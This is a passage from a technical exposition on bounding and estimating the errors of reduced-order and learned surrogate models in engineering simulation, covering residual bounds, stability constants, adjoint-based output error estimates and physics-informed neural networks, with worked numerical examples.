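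$$\lVert u - \hat u\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\alpha_{\text{LB}}}$$

In the example at $m = 2$, the residual is (0.143, −0.286), with a norm of 0.319. The smallest eigenvalue is 1.382, so the error is at most 0.319 / 1.382 = 0.231. The true error is 0.090, which gives an effectivity of about 2.6.

There is also a limit on how pessimistic the bound can be. If $\gamma$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, then $\lVert r\rVert \le \gamma\lVert e\rVert$, so

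$$\text{effectivity} = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\alpha_{\text{LB}}\,\lVert e\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{\alpha_{\text{LB}}}.$$

At $m = 2$, $\gamma$ is 3.618 and the limit is 2.62, so this bound is almost as loose as it could be. The same inequality also gives a lower bound on the error, $\lVert e\rVert \ge \lVert r\rVert/\gamma$. An engineer could therefore say that the error lies between 0.088 and 0.231 without knowing the exact solution.

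The result also depends on the norm engineers use to measure the error. *An introduction to POD-Greedy-Galerkin reduced basis method* (2022) uses an energy norm, $\sqrt{e^{\mathsf T} A e}$, which for an elastic structure corresponds to the strain energy of the error. The bound then divides the residual by $\sqrt{\alpha_{\text{LB}}}$ instead of $\alpha_{\text{LB}}$, and the effectivity in the example falls to 1.6. A bound in either norm may be a poor guide to the error in the specific output a decision depends on, so that output needs its own bound.

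### Choosing the next snapshot

Step 4 is known as a greedy algorithm, because it always deals with the worst remaining case first. Suppose the engineers in the example need values of $m$ from 0 to 4 and check the whole numbers, still with one snapshot:

| $m$ | Residual norm | Stability constant | Error bound | True error | Effectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.447 | 0.382 | 1.171 | 0.632 | 1.9 |
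| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.319 | 1.382 | 0.231 | 0.090 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 1.586 | 0.353 | 0.129 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.745 | 1.697 | 0.439 | 0.157 | 2.8 |

The bound is largest at $m = 0$, so they run the full model there next. Using the residual alone, they would have chosen $m = 4$, where the true error is only a quarter as large. The problem has only two unknowns, so two snapshots make the reduced model exact.

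*A numerically stable a posteriori error estimator for reduced basis approximations* (Buhr, Engwer and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to a more realistic problem, heat flow through a square plate made of four blocks, where the conductivity of each block can vary between 0.1 and 1. The full model has about 250,000 unknowns. The greedy algorithm searched a grid of 625 combinations of conductivities and built a basis of 35 snapshots. On 20 new random combinations, the bound was about two to five times the true error.

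A grid with five values per parameter has 625 points for four parameters but almost 10 million for ten. Nguyen (2024), in *Generative Reduced Basis Method*, notes that a training list may therefore leave gaps where the solution changes sharply and the reduced model may be inaccurate. The error bound still holds in these gaps. The online stage calculates a new bound for every prediction, so a user whose parameter values fall in a gap will see a large bound. A data-fit surrogate with a gap in its training data would return a prediction without this warning.

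Some problems also need too many snapshots. The Kolmogorov $n$-width is the best worst-case error that any basis of $n$ functions could achieve. For smooth heat flow, it usually shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. The width shrinks slowly if a shock wave moves as the parameter changes, because a weighted sum of shocks in the wrong places approximates one shock in the right place poorly. Nguyen proposes generating extra basis functions by applying nonlinear functions to the existing snapshots, which gives up to $N^2$ or $N^3$ basis functions from $N$ full solutions.

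### Bounding the stability constant

Engineers can calculate the residual directly, but the guarantee also depends on a reliable lower bound for the stability constant. In the example, increasing $m$ never reduces the smallest eigenvalue, so its value at $m = 0$, 0.382, is a valid lower bound for every $m \ge 0$. Reusing this value requires no further computation, but at $m = 2$ it raises the error bound from 0.231 to 0.84, more than nine times the true error.

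Using too large a constant is worse, because the result is no longer a bound. If an engineer calculated the constant at $m = 2$ and used it at $m = 0$, the supposed bound would be 0.324, about half the true error of 0.632. *A nonintrusive Reduced Basis Method applied to aeroacoustic simulations* (2014) similarly used a single stability constant, taken from the middle of the parameter range, in some of its test cases. The justification was that those cases had no resonant frequencies, so the constant should not vary much. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but using a single constant makes the result an estimate rather than a bound.

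The danger is greatest where the equations are nearly singular. As $m$ approaches −0.5, the smallest eigenvalue in the example approaches zero. At $m = -0.4$ the residual norm is 0.68, about twice its value at $m = 2$, but the true error is 5.04, about 56 times its value at $m = 2$. The correct constant, 0.079, gives a valid bound of 8.6. Still using 0.382 would give 1.8, which is below the true error. At $m = -0.5$ the equations have no solution and the constant is zero, so there is no bound.

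In structures and acoustics, the same thing happens near a resonance. The matrices in these problems often have both positive and negative eigenvalues, so engineers use a bound of the same form with a more general measure, the inf-sup constant. When vectors are measured by their ordinary length, this constant is the matrix's smallest singular value.

The successive constraint method calculates a lower bound for many parameter values without solving a large eigenvalue problem for each one. If $A(\mu)$ is a sum of fixed matrices $A_q$ with coefficients $\theta_q(\mu)$, the stability constant is the minimum of

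$$\theta_1(\mu)\,w_1 + \dots + \theta_Q(\mu)\,w_Q, \qquad w_q = \frac{v^{\mathsf T} A_q v}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

over all vectors $v$. The set of possible values of $(w_1, \dots, w_Q)$ is complicated, so the method replaces it with a larger set that has flat sides. The minimum over a larger set can only be lower, and a computer can find it quickly because the problem is now a linear program. According to *Reduced basis approximation and a posteriori error estimation* (2018), this program has $Q$ variables and $2Q + M$ constraints. The first $2Q$ constraints limit each $w_q$ to its own range, and each of the other $M$ comes from a parameter value at which engineers have already calculated the exact constant.

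Suppose the engineers know the constants at $m = 0$ and $m = 4$ in the example, 0.382 and 1.697. The linear program for $m = 2$ then gives a lower bound of 1.04 on the constant, whose true value is 1.382, and the error bound falls from 0.84 to 0.307. The vectors found at $m = 0$ and $m = 4$ also provide an upper bound of 1.53, so the engineers know how far off their lower bound could be and can calculate another exact constant if the gap is too wide.

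Smetana, Zahm and Patera (2018) point out in *Randomized residual-based error estimators for parametrized equations* that the successive constraint method can still take a lot of computing and give pessimistic results. *A Tree-Based Localized Reduced Basis Method for Parametrized Parabolic PDEs* (2026) uses it nonetheless, because there is generally no formula for the lower bound.

Another way to reduce the pessimism is to estimate the error first and apply the stability constant only to what the estimate misses. *A Least-Squares Finite Element Reduced Basis Method* (2020) takes this approach because the ordinary bound is extremely pessimistic when the constant is small. If $\hat e$ is any approximation of the error, then

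$$\lVert e\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \hat e\rVert + \frac{\lVert r - A\hat e\rVert}{\alpha_{\text{LB}}}.$$

In the example at $m = 2$, dividing each entry of the residual by the matching diagonal entry of the matrix gives a rough $\hat e$. With the crude constant of 0.382, this lowers the bound from 0.84 to 0.43.

### Round-off

A bound that holds in exact arithmetic may fail on a computer. To make the residual norm quick to calculate online, engineers expand its square into a sum of products that they can work out offline. In the example the sum is

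$$\lVert r\rVert^2 = 1 - 6a + a^2\,(10 - 2m + m^2).$$

At $m = 1$, where $a = 1/3$, this is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. A computer stores each term with a relative error of roughly $10^{-16}$, so it may return about $10^{-16}$ instead of zero. The square root of that is $10^{-8}$, so half the digits are lost. Rounding can also make the computed sum too small, or even negative, so at this level the result is no longer a strict bound.

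Dividing by a small stability constant can magnify an error of $10^{-8}$, which would otherwise rarely matter in engineering. Casenave, Ern and Lelièvre (2018), in *Accurate and efficient evaluation of the a posteriori error estimator*, describe an acoustic scattering problem with a stability constant of about $10^{-6}$, in which the computed bound did not fall below about $10^{-4}$. They found the same floor with a stability constant near 1 when the code used single-precision numbers, as some industrial codes do to save time. If the greedy algorithm's tolerance is below the floor, it never stops adding snapshots, even though the model may already be accurate enough.

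For the heated plate, the usual formula failed after 25 snapshots, at a relative error of about $10^{-7}$. With 35 snapshots, the computed bound was more than a million times the true error. When Buhr and colleagues used this faulty bound to choose the snapshots, the final basis was about 10,000 times less accurate than one built with a corrected bound.

Their correction subtracts before squaring. The cancellation comes from computing the square in expanded form, as in $x^2 - 2xy + y^2$, and computing $(x - y)^2$ directly loses much less accuracy. Offline, they construct a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans every possible residual. Online, they add up the residual's components along those vectors before squaring them. The amount of online computation grows at the same rate as before, and the bound stayed within a factor of about five of the true error for every basis they tried.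 Casenave and colleagues instead reconstruct the squared residual norm by interpolation.

Chen and colleagues offer another stable formula and an indicator that doesn't use the residual. The indicator bounds the error only up to an unknown constant factor. It is good enough for choosing snapshots, because the factor doesn't change which parameter value has the largest estimated error, but it cannot certify a prediction.

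### Problems that change over time

In a simulation that advances step by step, each step starts from the slightly wrong result of the last one. Whether these errors die out or grow depends on the physics. For heat flow and similar diffusion problems, Klein and Ohlberger (2025), in *Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization*, use the bound

$$\Big(\Delta t\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert e^k\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha_{\text{LB}}}\Big(\Delta t\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert r^k\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

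where $e^k$ and $r^k$ are the error and the residual at time step $k$, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. It has the same form as the steady bound, with sums over time in place of single values. Diffusion smooths out old errors, so they do not multiply.

*Reduced Basis A Posteriori Error Bounds for the Instationary Stokes Equations* (2012) gives error bounds for slow viscous flow. The formulas allow the bounds to grow over time, but in a test with 100 time steps, both the errors and the bounds stayed roughly constant.

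Problems without such damping are harder. Imagine a single quantity whose error grows at a rate equal to its own size, while the residual adds up to 0.001 per second. After ten seconds the error may have reached

$$0.001 \times (e^{10} - 1) \approx 22.$$

If the error instead decayed at the same rate, it would never exceed 0.001. An engineer who knows only that the rate is at most 1 in magnitude, not whether errors grow or decay, has to report 22. That bound is correct in both cases, but it is too large to be useful when errors decay.

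### Nonlinear problems

With nonlinear equations, the residual is no longer a fixed matrix times the error, so the derivation needs a substitute for the stability constant, which the properties of some materials can supply. In an electric motor, the magnetic field in the iron depends nonlinearly on the current, but a stronger field always requires more current. *Reduced basis methods for quasilinear elliptic PDEs* (2020) uses this kind of property to derive a residual bound for permanent-magnet motors. The upper limit on the bound's effectivity grows with the ratio between the steepest and flattest response of the magnetic material. This limit may be very high, because iron can be thousands of times easier to magnetise than air.

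In viscous flow, the fluid carries its own momentum along, which can amplify errors. *Certified Reduced-Order Surrogates and Stability Margins in Viscous Incompressible Flow* (2026) derives an error bound that requires a computed residual and a limit on how strongly the nonlinear terms respond to a change in the flow. A stable reduced model can still settle on the wrong answer, so stability alone is not enough. Engineers often speed up nonlinear reduced models further with hyper-reduction, which evaluates the nonlinear terms at only a few mesh points. They then have to calculate the limit from the hyper-reduced model they run.

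### Models that improve during use

Separating the offline and online stages makes sense if the reduced model will be used thousands of times. But a design optimisation may never reach most of the parameter range, so preparing a model for all of it wastes effort. Recent work therefore builds the model as the search proceeds. *Adaptive Reduced Basis Methods for Multiscale Problems and Large-scale PDE-constrained Optimization* (Keil, 2022) uses the reduced model only in a region where its estimated error is small. When the search reaches the edge of that region, the algorithm can run the full model and add the solution to the basis.

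Klein and Ohlberger add a machine-learning model to this scheme. The learned model is the fastest and least accurate of the three, followed by the reduced basis model and then the full model. The error bound helps determine when the algorithm has to move to a slower model and update the faster ones. In their numerical tests, the combination outperformed existing model-reduction approaches.

The residual bound can also apply to a learned model, because its derivation does not assume that $\hat u$ came from a projection. Suppose a neural network outputs (0.6, 0.25) for the two-equation example at $m = 2$. The residual is (0.05, −0.15), so the error is at most 0.158 / 1.382 = 0.114, and the true error is 0.05. The network needs no special mathematical properties, but it must return the whole solution, and engineers need the equations to compute the residual. They cannot use this method to check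 a surrogate that returns only a drag coefficient.

*Optimality-Based Control Space Reduction for Infinite-Dimensional Control Spaces* (2025) applies the adaptive idea to optimal control, such as finding the heating schedule that brings a part to a desired temperature. For a single problem, building a reduced model in advance can take more computation than solving the full problem, so the algorithm builds the model while solving. It calculates both lower and upper bounds on the error in the control, so users can see how sharp the upper bound is without knowing the exact answer.

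### Balanced truncation

For linear control systems, engineers can bound the error of a reduced model for every possible input before they run it. Such a system has an input $u(t)$, an output $y(t)$ and a list of internal states $x(t)$:

$$x' = Ax + bu, \qquad y = cx + du$$

Balanced truncation rewrites the states so that each one is as easy to excite from the input as it is to detect in the output. A number called a Hankel singular value, $\sigma_i$, measures how strongly each state connects the two. Engineers keep the $k$ states with the largest values and delete the rest. If the original system is stable and starts at rest, the error in the output satisfies

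$$\lVert y - \hat y\rVert \;\le\; 2\,(\sigma_{k+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\lVert u\rVert,$$

where the norms measure the total size of a signal over time, and a value shared by several states counts only once. An engineer can decide on a tolerable error first and then read off how many states to keep.

Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (*On the Tightness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound*, 2020) construct a system with four states and Hankel singular values of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Keeping two states gives an error bound of 2 × (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.22, which equals the worst-case error. They prove that the bound is exact whenever the deleted states share a certain sign, which determines whether their contributions to a steady output add up or partly cancel. They looked for this result after noticing that the bound was exact for a model of a power system.

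Unlike the reduced basis bound, this bound doesn't depend on the particular input, so it has to cover the worst case. It also applies only to linear systems whose properties stay fixed. *Infinite-dimensional bilinear and stochastic balanced truncation with error bounds* (2018) notes that a simple bound of this form, proportional to the deleted values, does not hold for systems driven by random noise.

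### Estimates that hold with a stated probability

Smetana and colleagues avoid the stability constant by giving up certainty. Their method draws a random vector $Z$ from a normal distribution and takes its inner product with the error $e$. On average, $(Z^{\mathsf T} e)^2$ equals $\lVert e\rVert^2$, so averaging this square over several random vectors estimates $\lVert e\rVert^2$.

The error itself is unknown, but the residual is not. Since $e = A^{-1} r$,

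$$Z^{\mathsf T} e = y^{\mathsf T} r, \qquad \text{where } A^{\mathsf T} y = Z.$$

The equation for $y$ is called a dual problem. In the two-equation example at $m = 2$, if $Z$ = (0.5, −1.2), solving the dual problem gives $y$ = (0.06, −0.38), and the product of $y$ and the residual is 0.117. This single sample is fairly close to the true error of 0.090, but another draw could have been much further away.

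With more random vectors, a large miss becomes unlikely. For $K \ge 3$ vectors, the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than a factor of $w$ is less than

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{e}}{w}\right)^{K},$$

as long as $w$ is greater than $\sqrt e$, where $e$ is now the number 2.718. Six vectors are enough for the estimate to be within a factor of four of the true error with more than 99.5% probability, whatever the number of unknowns. Multiplying the estimate by four then gives a limit that the error respects with at least that probability. To be within a factor of ten at a billion parameter values at once, with a 0.01% chance of any failure, Smetana and colleagues need only 17 vectors.

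These probabilities are over the random draw of the vectors, so they require no assumption about which parameter values users will choose. But they assume that the dual problems, which are as large as the original one, are solved exactly. To make the estimate fast, Smetana and colleagues build a second reduced model for the dual solutions, so the estimate also depends on that model's accuracy. *Randomized residual-based error estimators for the Proper Generalized Decomposition approximation* (Smetana and Zahm, 2019) extends the approach to another type of reduced model and tests it on vibrating and elastic structures.

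### Distance to the full model and distance to reality

Nearly all of these bounds and estimates cover only the difference between a reduced model and its full-order model, not numerical error or model error. If a programming mistake makes the full-order solution wrong, the bound limits only the reduced model's distance from that wrong solution.

Mathematicians can extend the guarantee to the exact solution of the equations, so that it includes the mesh error. One obstacle is the stability constant. When this constant is a smallest eigenvalue, its value on a mesh is never lower than its exact value, so using the mesh value could make the bound too small. *On Computing Coercivity Constants in Linear Variational Problems Through Eigenvalue Analysis* (2022) therefore works out how quickly the mesh value approaches the exact one.

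*Certification of PGD reduced-order models with separated spatial variables* (Ruel, Chamoin and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error differently, for heat flow and other diffusion in thin plates. The reduced model is a sum of products, each of a function across the plate and a function through its thickness. The method computes a temperature field that meets the boundary conditions and a heat-flow field that conserves energy exactly. The true solution satisfies both requirements and also obeys the conduction law, which links heat flow to temperature differences. The amount by which the two computed fields violate that law limits the error. Ruel and colleagues use the result to decide whether to refine the mesh or add more products.

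Engineers still have to estimate the model error by comparing predictions with measurements, and a bound on the reduced model's error makes that comparison more precise. In the heat exchanger example, the model error was between 0.9 and 9.1 watts at $k = 1$. If a reduced model had supplied the prediction, and that prediction was guaranteed to be within 2 watts of the full model's, the engineers would extend the interval by 2 watts at each end, to between −1.1 and 11.1 watts, without assuming anything about how the surrogate's error is distributed.

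## Estimating the error in a single quantity of interest

The bounds in the previous section limit the error over the whole solution, such as the temperature at every point of a plate. The error in a single quantity of interest can be much larger or smaller than you would expect from the overall error.

The two-equation example shows both. At $m = 2$, the reduced model with one snapshot gives (0.571, 0.286), while the exact solution is (0.6, 0.2).

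| Output | True value | Reduced value | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, by length | 0.632 | 0.639 | 14% |
| $u_1$ | 0.600 | 0.571 | 5% |
| $u_2$ | 0.200 | 0.286 | 43% |
| $3u_1 + u_2$ | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0% |

The 14% is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true solution. This figure would mislead an engineer who needed $u_2$, and an engineer who needed $3u_1 + u_2$ might reject a model that computes that quantity exactly.

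### The adjoint problem

A linear output is a weighted sum of the unknowns, $Q(u) = q^{\mathsf T} u$. For $u_2$, the weights are $q = (0, 1)$. The adjoint problem, also called the dual problem, uses these weights as its right-hand side:

$$A^{\mathsf T} z = q$$

The adjoint solution $z$ has one entry for each equation in the model, which gives the change in the output when the right-hand side of that equation increases by one. For $u_2$ at $m = 2$, the adjoint solution is (0.2, 0.4), so adding 0.1 to the right-hand side of the second equation raises $u_2$ by 0.04.

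In a physical problem, the adjoint solution measures how strongly a disturbance at each place affects the output. Take a metal rod of length 1 with both ends held at zero degrees, and let the output be the temperature at its midpoint. In suitable units, the adjoint solution rises in a straight line from 0 at each end to 0.25 in the middle. A little extra heat released at the midpoint therefore raises the output ten times as much as the same heat released at 0.05 from one end, where the adjoint is 0.025. In a flow, the largest adjoint values tend to lie upstream of the output, because the fluid carries disturbances downstream. *Goal-Oriented Error Estimation for Least-Squares Finite Element Methods* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) includes a flow test case in which the solution changes steeply along one side of the domain and the adjoint solution does so along the opposite side.

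The residual $r$ acts as a disturbance of this kind. As before, the error $e = u - \hat u$ satisfies $Ae = r$, so

$$Q(u) - Q(\hat u) = q^{\mathsf T} e = (A^{\mathsf T} z)^{\mathsf T} e = z^{\mathsf T} A e = z^{\mathsf T} r.$$

The error in the output is exactly the residual weighted by the adjoint solution. In the example, the residual is (0.143, −0.286), which gives

$$0.2 \times 0.143 + 0.4 \times (-0.286) = -0.086.$$

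This is the true error, 0.200 − 0.286, which is negative because the reduced value is too high. The formula needs no stability constant because the adjoint solution already accounts for how strongly the equations amplify a residual's effect on this output.

The identity also explains why the reduced model gave the exact value of $3u_1 + u_2$. The adjoint solution for this output is (2, 1), which is the snapshot, and the projection makes the residual perpendicular to the snapshot. A reduced model of this type gives the exact value of any linear output whose adjoint solution lies in the span of its basis.

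Each quantity of interest needs its own adjoint problem. Peak stress is harder to handle because it isn't a weighted sum, and the location of the peak may move as the design changes. An engineer can instead use the average stress over a small region around the expected peak.

### Approximate adjoints

Solving the adjoint problem exactly takes about as much computing as solving the full model, which would give the output directly. In practice, engineers therefore approximate the adjoint, so the identity gives only an estimate of the error.

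Suppose the engineers in the example solve the adjoint problem once, at $m = 1$, and reuse the result at $m = 2$. The frozen adjoint is (0.333, 0.667), and the estimated error is −0.143, about 1.7 times the true error. If they had frozen it at $m = 4$ instead, the estimate would be −0.048, just over half the true error. They cannot tell from the calculation whether the estimate is too large or too small.

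The worst choice is to approximate the adjoint in the same basis as the solution. The residual is perpendicular to everything in that basis, so the estimated error is always zero. *Goal oriented error estimation for adaptive sampling of PINNS* (Govoeyi and Richter, 2026) explains that the same thing happens in the standard finite-element method if engineers solve the adjoint problem on the same mesh with the same type of functions. The weighted residual is then zero however inaccurate the solution is.

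### The dual-weighted residual method

Becker and Rannacher developed the dual-weighted residual method in the 1990s to estimate this kind of error in finite-element simulations. Here the approximate solution is the one on the mesh, and the exact solution is that of the differential equation, so the method estimates numerical error. It works as follows:

1. Solve the original problem on the current mesh.
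2. Approximate the adjoint solution more accurately than that mesh normally allows.
3. Weight the residual with this adjoint solution, and add up the contributions from all the mesh cells to estimate the output error.
4. Stop if the estimate is within the tolerance. Otherwise, divide the cells with the largest contributions into smaller ones and start again.

Richardson extrapolation estimates the same error by comparing several meshes, but it doesn't show where the error comes from. The dual-weighted residual method can leave the mesh coarse where the solution is inaccurate, as long as errors there hardly affect the output.

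For the second step, engineers can solve the adjoint problem with higher-order functions, but this may take much more computing than solving the original problem. Govoeyi and Richter recommend solving the adjoint problem on the original mesh and then fitting smoother, higher-order functions through the result.

The third step is harder than it looks because the contributions $\eta_i$ from different cells have different signs. They cancel in the total, but refinement depends on their individual sizes. Govoeyi and Richter therefore compare

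$$\frac{\sum_i |\eta_i|}{\left|\sum_i \eta_i\right|}$$

with 1. If the contributions are +50, −49 and +1, the total is 2 but the ratio is 50, and the algorithm would refine two cells whose errors almost cancel. With the most obvious way of dividing the estimate among cells, the ratio grows in proportion to $1/h$, where $h$ is the cell size, so the problem gets worse as the mesh gets finer. One remedy is to divide the estimate with overlapping weight functions that add up to 1 everywhere.

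The final estimate is signed and often very accurate, but Govoeyi and Richter stress that it is "not a strict bound".

### Nonlinear problems

With nonlinear equations, engineers linearise the problem around the approximate solution before forming the adjoint. The identity then has a remainder:

$$Q(u) - Q(\hat u) = z^{\mathsf T} r + R$$

For smooth equations, $R$ is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so it becomes negligible as the approximation improves. $R$ depends on the unknown exact solution, and the method leaves it out.

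Suppose a spring stiffens as it stretches, so that the force at extension $u$ is $u + u^3$. Under a force of 10, the true extension is 2. The linearised stiffness at $\hat u$ is $1 + 3\hat u^2$, and the adjoint is one divided by that stiffness.

| Approximate extension | Residual | Adjoint | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.241 | 0.0845 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

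When the simulation is close to the exact solution, the estimate is 5% too large. Further away, it is twice the true error, even with an exact solution to the linearised adjoint problem. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the simulation is least accurate. For finite-element solutions, another version averages a weighted residual of the original problem with a weighted residual of the adjoint problem. Its remainder shrinks with the cube of the errors but is still unknown.

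### Guaranteed bounds on an output

To get a guarantee, engineers can bound the effect of the adjoint's own error. They start by using the estimate to correct the output. If $\hat z$ is any approximation of the adjoint solution, the corrected output is

$$\hat Q = Q(\hat u) + \hat z^{\mathsf T} r.$$

The adjoint approximation has a residual of its own, $r_d = q - A^{\mathsf T}\hat z$. Substituting it gives the remaining error and a bound on it:

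$$|Q(u) - \hat Q| = |r_d^{\mathsf T} e| \;\le\; \lVert r_d\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert r_d\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}{\alpha_{\text{LB}}}$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{LB}}$ is the lower bound on the stability constant from the previous section. Casenave and colleagues give this bound for reduced basis models, with a second reduced basis for the adjoint problem. Engineers can then quickly calculate the corrected output and its bound for each new parameter value.

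The table applies the formula to $u_2$ at $m = 2$, where the true value is 0.200.

| Adjoint approximation | Estimated error | Corrected output | Remaining error (size) | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same basis as the solution | 0 | 0.286 | 0.086 | 0.222 |
| Solved at $m = 1$ | −0.143 | 0.143 | 0.057 | 0.154 |
| Solved at $m = 1.9$ | −0.089 | 0.196 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

The bound holds in every row, including the first, where the estimated error is zero but the true error is not. The bound multiplies the residual of the solution by that of the adjoint, so halving both reduces it to a quarter.

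Multiplying the two lengths ignores direction, so the bound can be much larger than the error. The remaining error, $r_d^{\mathsf T} e$, is small if the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, but the product of their lengths doesn't depend on the angle between them. In a large simulation, the solution may be inaccurate near one corner and the adjoint near the opposite corner. The output is then accurate because the two errors barely overlap, but the bound is as large as if they coincided.

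### Output bounds for least-squares methods

Wu and Zhang study these products for least-squares finite-element methods, which treat a quantity such as temperature and its flux, here the heat flow, as separate unknowns and solve for both by minimizing the violation of the equations. The size of the remaining violation, $\eta_p$, estimates the error without extra work. They solve the adjoint problem the same way to get a second estimator, $\eta_d$.

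Their solutions don't satisfy the perpendicularity condition on which the usual finite-element output formula relies. They avoid the problem by using a corrected output, like the one above, whose error formula holds for any approximation that meets the fixed boundary values. They prove that

$$|Q(u) - \hat Q| \;\le\; C\,\eta_p\,\eta_d.$$

With the simplest elements and sufficiently smooth solutions, halving the mesh spacing should therefore cut the output error to about a quarter. Mathematicians call such a result reliable, but the constant $C$ depends on the problem, and Wu and Zhang do not calculate it. The product $\eta_p\eta_d$ shows how quickly the error must fall, but without a value for $C$ it isn't the kind of error bound a safety case needs.

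Zhang (2026), in *Signed QoI Gaps for Goal-Oriented Error Estimation*, gives the constant for some problems without flow. If the computed fluxes conserve energy exactly, $C$ is 1 and the product is a true bound. If a reaction consumes the substance everywhere, the constant is also 1 for a suitably weighted product. Zhang has no such result for problems with flow.

Wu and Zhang also use the two estimators to decide which cells to refine. Multiplying the two local values in each cell seems natural, but it can fail badly. Suppose there are two cells, with local values of 1 and 0 for the solution and 0 and 1 for the adjoint. Both products are zero, so the algorithm would refine neither cell, although the product of the global estimators is 1. Wu and Zhang instead add the squares of the local values, after scaling each by the ratio of the global estimators:

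$$\eta_K^2 = \frac12\left(\frac{\eta_d}{\eta_p}\,\eta_{p,K}^2 + \frac{\eta_p}{\eta_d}\,\eta_{d,K}^2\right)$$

In the example, each cell gets 1/2. In general, the values add up to exactly $\eta_p\eta_d$. Wu and Zhang don't claim that this gives the most efficient sequence of meshes.

### The gap between two output values

Zhang looks for a sharper way to decide when to stop refining. Zhang calculates the output twice from the same approximate solutions, once using the temperatures and once using the computed heat flows in place of the temperature gradients. The difference between the two values, called the signed gap, is proved to equal a weighted overlap of two mismatches. The first is between the computed heat flow and the flow that the temperatures imply, and the second is the corresponding mismatch in the adjoint problem. Unlike the product bound, this overlap keeps the signs.

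How well the gap between the two values estimates the error depends on where the true value lies. Suppose the two values are 100 and 104. If the true value is 101, the errors are 1 and 3, and the gap of 4 slightly exceeds the larger error. Whenever the true value lies between the two values, the gap is between one and two times the larger error. But if the true value is 110, the errors are 10 and 6, and the gap is still only 4. The engineer doesn't know which case applies, so the gap is an estimate.

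Zhang compared the methods on several standard test problems. The table gives each result as a multiple of the true error in the temperature-based value on the finest mesh. The product is $\eta_p\eta_d$ without the constant.

| Test problem | Product | Dual-weighted residual | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and output in opposite corners | 24 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Flow with thin boundary layers | 297 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
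| Checkerboard of two materials | 3.1 | 0.22 | 1.84 |

The dual-weighted residual estimate was almost perfect in two cases but only 22% of the true error in the third, Kellogg's problem. There, one material conducts about 161 times as well as the other, and the solution changes extremely sharply where the four blocks meet. The adjoint solution has the same kind of singularity, and higher-order functions on the same mesh do little to improve the approximation of it. The adjoint computed in the method's second step, which is meant to be more accurate, was therefore hardly better. The gap doesn't require a better adjoint, and it remained close to the larger of the two errors.

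A pessimistic product can lead to much unnecessary computing. In the flow problem, solved with the least-squares method, the product was 123 times the gap. Both are roughly inversely proportional to the number of mesh points, so refining until the product met the tolerance would take about 123 times as many points as refining until the gap did. Zhang therefore recommends using the least-squares estimators to choose where to refine and the gap to decide when to stop.

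That rule is reasonable for routine design work, but it can stop too early. On two of the 33 meshes in the flow problem, the gap was less than half the larger error. The failure was more serious when Zhang increased the strength of a chemical reaction in the same kind of flow. With the strongest reaction, both values had errors of about 0.83, but the gap was only 0.00022. The output grows with the reaction strength, so 0.83 is a tiny fraction of it. Still, a stopping rule with a tolerance of 0.001 would have accepted an error more than 800 times that size.

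The gap failed because both values contained the same reaction error, which cancelled in the subtraction. To fix this, Zhang computes a third output value that uses only the fluxes and does not contain this error. For the three strongest reactions tested, the difference between this value and the temperature-based one was within 3% of the true error. With weak reactions, however, the third value was inaccurate, and the same difference overestimated the error by factors of 14 to 255. An engineer therefore has to know which process dominates before choosing which values to compare.

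The two values must also come from separate calculations. If the software calculates the heat flow by differentiating the temperatures, the gap is zero however large the error is.

### Physics-informed neural networks

A physics-informed neural network takes a position as input and returns the solution at that position. Developers train it by penalising violations of the differential equation and its boundary conditions at a set of sample points, so they need little or no data from a conventional solver. Because the network represents the whole solution, they can calculate the solution's residual and weight that residual with an adjoint.

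Govoeyi and Richter train a second network to approximate the adjoint solution. Earlier work by Minakowski and Richter used a finite-element adjoint, which needs a mesh and so loses one of the main advantages of these networks, that they can handle problems with many dimensions. The second network can have the same architecture as the first. The sum of two such networks is generally not a network of the same size, so the networks don't form a basis in the usual sense, and the cancellation that makes the finite-element estimate zero need not occur.

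In the first test, the network solved a diffusion equation on a square, and the output was the integral of the solution over the square. The estimate followed the true output error closely from early in training, including a change of sign around the 220th of 2,000 training rounds (epochs).

The local contributions were less useful at first. Their total was accurate, but only because large positive and negative values cancelled, as in a finite-element mesh. Govoeyi and Richter reduced these values by training another approximation of the adjoint, with its inner parameters copied from the main network and frozen, and subtracting it. They then replaced the roughly 5,000 sample points, placing more of the new ones where the local contributions were large. The output error then fell faster, and to a lower level, than with evenly distributed points. In a five-dimensional problem, the same approach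 reduced the output error by about a factor of ten, although the errors fluctuated so much that the published curves show averages over ten epochs.

These results estimate the error but don't bound it. Govoeyi and Richter call their basic estimator "highly heuristic" because the error in the adjoint network is unknown. They also calculate the integrals from sample points, which adds another error. In the variant that minimises energy, the estimate is for a problem that enforces the boundary conditions only through a penalty. It leaves out the difference between that problem and the original one, which shrinks as the penalty grows.

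All the tests used the same simple diffusion equation, and none had a singular solution like the checkerboard's, where even a higher-order adjoint missed most of the error. Govoeyi and Richter say it is still an open question why such rough approximations of the adjoint give accurate estimates. Without an answer, a developer can't tell in advance which problems will make the estimate fail.

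## Evidence for surrogates learned from data

Residual methods can check a network that returns a whole temperature or velocity field, but most learned surrogates return only a few numbers, such as a lift coefficient. Engineers have to compare these surrogates with simulation runs, then find another way to judge their accuracy under conditions they haven't simulated.

### What is missing without an equation

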